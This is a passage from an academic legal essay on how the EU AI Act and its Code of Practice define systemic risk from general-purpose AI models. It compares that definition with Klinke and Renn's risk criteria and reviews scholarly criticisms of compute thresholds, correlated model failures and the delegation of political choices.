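Klinke and Renn describe hazards of any origin, not just the risks of one class of product as the Act does, but several of their criteria have counterparts in the Act or the Code.

**Author's comparison**

| Klinke and Renn | Act and Code | Likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Chain reactions; modelling of how harm might arise | Partial: difficulty in tracing causes is not a condition |
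| Uncertainty | Safety margins and the precautionary principle | Partial: affects the assessment, not the definition |
| Ambiguity | Possible consultation of lay people and civil society | Weak: conflict over values is not a characteristic |
| Ripple effects | Spread across the value chain; chain reactions | Partial: the required kind of spread is narrower |
| Reversibility and persistency | Difficult or impossible to reverse | Close |
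| Delay | High velocity | Nearly opposite |
| Violation of equity | Asymmetric impact | Possible overlap |
| No counterpart | Specific to the most advanced models | None |

The closest match between Klinke and Renn's criteria and the Code's characteristics is reversibility. The Code refers to persistent changes that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy, which also covers Klinke and Renn's persistency. The two differ on timing. Klinke and Renn worried about harm that appears long after its cause, as with gradual climate change, whereas the Code emphasises harm that arrives too fast for a response. A model that slowly eroded people's ability to judge evidence would meet Klinke and Renn's delay criterion but would not have the Code's characteristic of velocity.

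Asymmetric impact compares the number of people or events that cause harm with the size of the harm. Klinke and Renn's concept of equity is about who benefits and who bears the risk. Both apply when a small criminal group uses a model to extort money from thousands of hospitals, but only asymmetric impact applies when one engineer's honest mistake disables a service that everyone, including the engineer, relied on.

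The difference in how harm spreads matters more. If a criminal uses a model to plan a cyberattack that closes a hospital whose staff have never used the model, the patients suffer a ripple effect but are not part of the model's value chain. The Code still treats cyber offence as systemic, so its drafters must have read the value chain condition broadly, perhaps by counting the criminal as the last user in the chain. Such harm may also reach finance. In June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (2026) issued a warning about systemic cyber risks from the most advanced AI models.

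### A biological model at the edge

ESM3 is a protein-design model that the American company EvolutionaryScale introduced in 2024. A 2026 paper argues that it should count as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Training its largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations. This is roughly a ninth of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply.

The European Commission could still consider designating ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. It describes this power as a way to capture models whose impact equals that of the most advanced ones. But it can designate only a general-purpose model, which must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins, and so supports many tasks in medicine and industry, but all of them lie within biology. Under the Commission's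 2025 guidelines, one test of a general-purpose model is whether it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins instead. Because the test is only indicative, failing it makes designation harder but does not rule it out.

If ESM3 counted as a general-purpose model, the next dispute would be over its capabilities. It may match or exceed the leading general models at designing proteins, but it cannot draft a contract or write software. The Act does not specify whether a model must match the most advanced ones overall or only in the capability that creates the risk. The second reading better suits the purpose of preventing biological attacks, but it could also cover many specialised models that are not advanced overall.

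The evidence that ESM3 is dangerous is indirect. EvolutionaryScale used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58 percent of its sequence with the nearest known one. This shows that the model can produce working proteins very different from natural ones, but not that it could help someone make a weapon. Klinke and Renn would treat this gap in the evidence as uncertainty. If the possible damage were large or irreversible, they would recommend a precautionary response, regardless of what else the model can do. If a chatbot and a protein model could give an attacker the same help, the Act might impose the extra duties only on the chatbot's provider.

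## How scholars use the older concept to criticise the Act

The contrast between the chatbot and the protein model suggests that the Act's category of systemic risk may not match the dangers that concern legislators. Several scholars make similar criticisms, but they rely on Renn and Klinke's concept to very different degrees.

### How far each author relies on it

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) relies most on the older concept. Carey takes one definition of systemic risk from the OECD report, and the four properties from Klinke and Renn and from Renn's later work. He does not distinguish between the versions. For example, he uses Renn's 2016 statement that systemic risks are stochastic to explain uncertainty, although the 2006 article treated chance as only one source of uncertainty. For new AI models, ignorance is probably a more important source than chance.

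Carey introduces the four properties but makes little use of them. His main objections draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who studied how law copes with an unknown future, and on the legal scholar Julia Black. Most of his criticism does not depend on Klinke and Renn. He also follows Ebers and Kusche in finding the Act's use of risk arbitrary. Kusche, too, works mainly from Luhmann and does not build on Renn's concept.

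Hacker and colleagues collect seven definitions of systemic risk, including Renn's from 2022. The others come from finance, network science, climate research and nuclear safety, and their history of the term is mainly about finance. From these definitions they derive four dimensions: the scale of harm, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complexity that makes cascades hard to predict. They leave out ambiguity, which Renn's definition includes.

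In *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, Palumbo (2026) infers from the recitals of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act that a risk can be systemic because it comes from a large technical system, or because it threatens a social system such as public debate. This is close to the OECD sense, although Palumbo cites Renn and colleagues only in footnotes, as literature on finance.

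Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario approach systemic risk through the study of dynamical systems, according to Palumbo's summary of their 2025 article. Their approach is closer to the mathematics of Lucas and colleagues than to the four properties from 2006. They find that no unified theory of systemic risk exists for society as an interconnected system.

### A fixed threshold for an uncertain risk

Carey's main argument has three premises:

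1. Systemic risk is complex, uncertain and ambiguous, and research on the social effects of AI is too young to settle what the harms will be.
2. The Act divides general-purpose models into only two classes, with and without systemic risk, by comparing their training compute with a fixed number or their capabilities with those of the most advanced models.
3. Neither comparison identifies a particular harm, and the Commission can adjust the standards only after the technology has changed.

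He concludes that the Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law instead of reducing it.

Scientific opinion can change after legislators have turned it into a rule. Carey illustrates this danger with European rules on fishing nets, an example he takes from King and Thornhill. The rules set the size of the mesh so that small fish could escape and stocks would recover. Scientists later questioned catching the larger fish, because it removed those most likely to produce large offspring.

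Training compute is an imperfect measure of risk. Carey notes that developers can make a model more capable by using more computation when it runs, which does not count as training compute. A smaller model built into critical infrastructure might also be more dangerous than a larger one that few people use. In *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence*, Ebers (2024) also considers the category of general-purpose models inconsistent with a genuinely risk-based approach.

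Legislators can use a threshold to decide who has duties without claiming that it measures risk. A city might require fire inspections for all buildings above six storeys, even though some lower buildings are more dangerous. The city uses height only to choose which buildings to inspect, and the inspectors assess the danger. Hacker and colleagues accept thresholds for purposes such as sparing small firms, giving companies a clear rule and focusing enforcement on the most likely sources of harm. The Digital Services Act applies some duties only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, without implying that smaller platforms are harmless.

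Hacker and colleagues want the AI Act to make the same separation between describing the danger and choosing whom to regulate. The Act currently combines the two because it defines systemic risk by reference to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The defence of thresholds therefore answers Carey's objection to the number but does not justify the Act's wording.

Carey also overstates the threshold's effect when he writes that it assumes smaller models pose no systemic risk. As he explains elsewhere in the article, the Act allows exceptions on both sides of the threshold. He also mistakenly describes the threshold as a rate per second, when it is a total. He applies Luhmann's phrase about "empty" formulas to the threshold, but the phrase fits the Act's definition of systemic risk better. Developers can estimate their training compute in advance, so the threshold gives them more certainty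 than most legal tests do. A provider above it knows that it has duties, but learns little from the definition about which harms to look for.

The first premise also does not count against regulating early. A duty to test powerful models before anyone fully understands their effects fits Klinke and Renn's precautionary response. Whether 10²⁵ is a good threshold depends on how many dangerous models fall below it, and Carey does not try to estimate that number.

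### Interactions between models

In finance, systemic risk comes from interactions between institutions more than from the properties of any one of them. Hacker and colleagues apply this idea to AI and object that the Act locates systemic risk in single models. They distinguish four levels at which it can arise:

- **One model:** many services depend on the same model, so one fault, such as a bias against certain applicants, appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
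- **Several models:** different models fail together because they have similar training data or designs. In a financial market, for example, they might all react to bad news in the same way and make prices swing further.
- **Model and platform:** a platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces. Hacker and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X.
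- **Model and institution:** public authorities or banks build a model into important decisions. If a police force uses a system trained on biased records to decide where to patrol, it may repeat the old bias.

The Act deals best with the first level, because a provider can examine its own model and ask what would happen if thousands of firms relied on it. The second level is much harder. Suppose ten banks use ten different models to assess loans, and each model has a 10 percent chance of badly misjudging a certain kind of borrower. The chance that all ten banks make the mistake is one in ten billion if the errors are independent, but one in ten if the models learned from the same data and always err together. Testing any single model would show the same 10 percent in both cases.

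Carey describes a related gap between models and the systems built on them. A model cannot perform a task until someone builds it into a system, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Harm therefore occurs through systems, yet the Act places most of its systemic-risk duties on the providers of models. People who build systems on these models mainly have to meet transparency requirements, such as marking AI-generated content, unless the Act classes their system as high-risk. A chatbot that millions of people consult about politics might not count as high-risk.

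Carey goes too far when he infers that every system containing a model with systemic risk also carries that risk. A bakery that uses an advanced model to answer questions about its opening hours does not endanger society. Whether a system carries systemic risk depends on what it can do, how many people use it and what relies on it.

The Act does require providers to assess systemic risks that arise from a model's use as well as from its development, and under the Code they should also consider chain reactions. But a provider cannot normally inspect its competitors' training data, so it would struggle to discover that the ten banks' models fail together.

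When a company builds a model into a very large platform, the AI Act presumes that complying with the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk also satisfies the AI Act's rules, unless significant further risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues argue that this presumption can work only if companies assess the model and the platform together. An error that would mislead one person in a private conversation may reach millions through a search engine.

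One remedy would be to give more duties to the firms that build systems or adapt models. Carey concedes that this could burden small firms disproportionately and spread risk management across so many companies that it is hard to maintain. A start-up with five employees cannot test a model as thoroughly as the company that trained it.

This is a good objection to placing the same duties on everyone, but it does not refute the criticism. The Commission already supervises all providers of general-purpose models and could, in principle, compare how their models fail, much as the European Systemic Risk Board monitors the whole financial system. That would help find correlated failures without burdening small firms, although it would not close the gap between models and systems.

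### The conditions in the definition

Hacker and colleagues also argue that the definition excludes real systemic risks. They hold that a model can cause grave and widespread harm without being among the most advanced, and that such harm need not be economic. But the Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities and to have a significant impact on the "Union market". How much these conditions exclude depends on how courts and the Commission interpret them.

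Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of "specific". The strictest requires that a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, exist only in the most advanced models. That would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help attackers to some degree. The loosest requires only that the risk come from abilities the most advanced models possess, even if weaker models share them. The ability to write text would then be enough, so the risk of false or discriminatory text could easily qualify. But the Code and the Commission's guidelines describe high-impact capabilities more narrowly, and the Act ties them to advanced performance.

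Hacker and colleagues conclude that the remaining reading prevails, though they would prefer a more open definition. On this reading, a risk is specific if its level is significantly higher in the most advanced models. If an older model and the newest one each cause an expected 1,000 cases of fraud a year, the risk is not specific. If the older model causes 10 cases and the newest 100, it probably is, although far fewer people suffer. The condition can therefore exclude a risk that is already large, because it depends on how much the risk increases.

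False model outputs, often called hallucinations, are the hardest of their test cases. Chelli and colleagues, whom Hacker and colleagues cite, found hallucination rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for the more advanced GPT-4. If frequency were all that mattered, the risk would be lower in the better model and could not be specific to it. But a better model may also write more convincingly and add sources that look sound, so people may be more likely to act on its mistakes. A simple formula includes both effects:

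expected harm = answers × share that are false × share of false answers acted on × average harm

Suppose each model gives 1,000 answers. The older one gives 400 false answers, and if people act on 10 percent of them, 40 cause harm. The newer one gives 290, and if people act on 20 percent, 58 cause harm. At these error rates, the newer model does more harm if people are at least 38 percent more likely to act on each of its false answers. The error rates come from models now several generations old, and the 10 and 20 percent figures are invented, so the calculation doesn't show whether today's best models pose a greater risk.

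Hacker and colleagues see only a "narrow road" to treating hallucinations as a systemic risk under the Act. They find the evidence on bias and model size mixed, but they are more confident that large-scale discrimination qualifies, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. The same reasoning should apply to false answers. The newer model in the example would do more harm if it gave twice as many answers, even if its mistakes were no more convincing. The case for treating hallucinations as a systemic risk may therefore be stronger than they suggest, though they do not say how large an increase in risk would be significant.

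If the condition about the Union market refers only to commerce, a provider could dismiss serious harm to democracy by arguing that the economic effects were too indirect. Hacker and colleagues prefer to treat the market as a legal order that includes fundamental rights, but they would ultimately remove the condition from the definition.

Palumbo suggests that the market condition may make little practical difference. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act both rest on the Union's power to regulate the internal market, so the AI Act's "on the Union market" may cover much the same risks as the Digital Services Act's "in the Union". The AI Act also mentions negative effects on "society as a whole", which leaves its category of systemic risk almost open-ended. If Palumbo is right, the market condition is mostly a drafting problem, and the requirement that risks be specific to advanced capabilities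 is the one that excludes real dangers.

### Who decides which risks matter

Klinke and Renn wanted affected people to take part when a dispute about risk concerns values, such as how much discrimination or manipulation a society should accept in return for a useful product. But under the Act, providers assess their own models, and they helped to draft the Code. Together, Klinke and Renn's advice and these facts support the complaint that the firms creating the risks have too much influence over what counts as a risk. Neither Carey nor Hacker and colleagues base the complaint on that advice, but both have related concerns.

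Carey fears that developers will use their technical expertise to favour risks they can measure. He points out that the Code's third draft moved fundamental rights from the systemic risks that providers had to assess to a list of other risks they could consider. Hacker and colleagues find that the final version still leaves fundamental rights out of its four specified risks, apart from a limited overlap with harmful manipulation.

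In the Code's defence, more than a thousand parties joined the consultation, including academics, civil society organisations and companies. But the number of participants does not measure how much influence each had, and a consultation of organisations is not the same as a discussion among affected people. Providers must also consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks beyond the specified four, though the final judgement is left to them.

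Loi and colleagues describe a further obstacle, which Hacker and colleagues summarise as a "convergence problem". Computer scientists, social scientists, engineers and lawyers can identify systemic risks in legitimate but incompatible ways, and neither regulators nor companies have a principled basis for choosing between them. This resembles ambiguity in Klinke and Renn's sense. A larger consultation might reveal more of these disagreements without resolving them.

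Palumbo (2026), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, turns the concern about who decides into a legal argument. In *Meroni v High Authority*, the EU's highest court limited the powers that EU institutions may delegate to others. Palumbo infers from this and later cases that only the legislature may make political choices, meaning choices that require weighing conflicting interests without objective criteria a court could review. In one of the later cases, the Council had given guards at sea borders powers to seize ships and apprehend people. The court held that powers interfering so seriously with fundamental rights required the legislature's involvement.

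Palumbo argues that decisions about systemic risk can be political in the same way. A provider may have to decide what a healthy public debate requires, or when to limit access to information to protect that debate. Neither the provider nor the Commission, which supervises these decisions, is the legislature. In *Delegated powers, political choices*, Palumbo warns that the lack of objective criteria makes arbitrary decisions more likely.

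The argument is stronger against the Digital Services Act, under which platforms may remove or demote lawful posts. For the AI Act, Palumbo claims only that similar restrictions cannot be ruled out, for example if a chatbot that works like a search engine withholds information. The court has never applied these limits to laws that require companies to manage risks. Legislators routinely leave technical decisions to others, and a provider needs little political discretion to decide that its model should not help people make nerve agents.

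Adding fundamental rights to the Code's specified risks would fill the gap that Hacker and colleagues identify. But it would also require companies to make more of the choices that Palumbo wants to reserve for the legislature, such as how far a model may influence voters or which differences in treatment are unfair. To meet both objections, the legislature would have to decide more of these questions itself.
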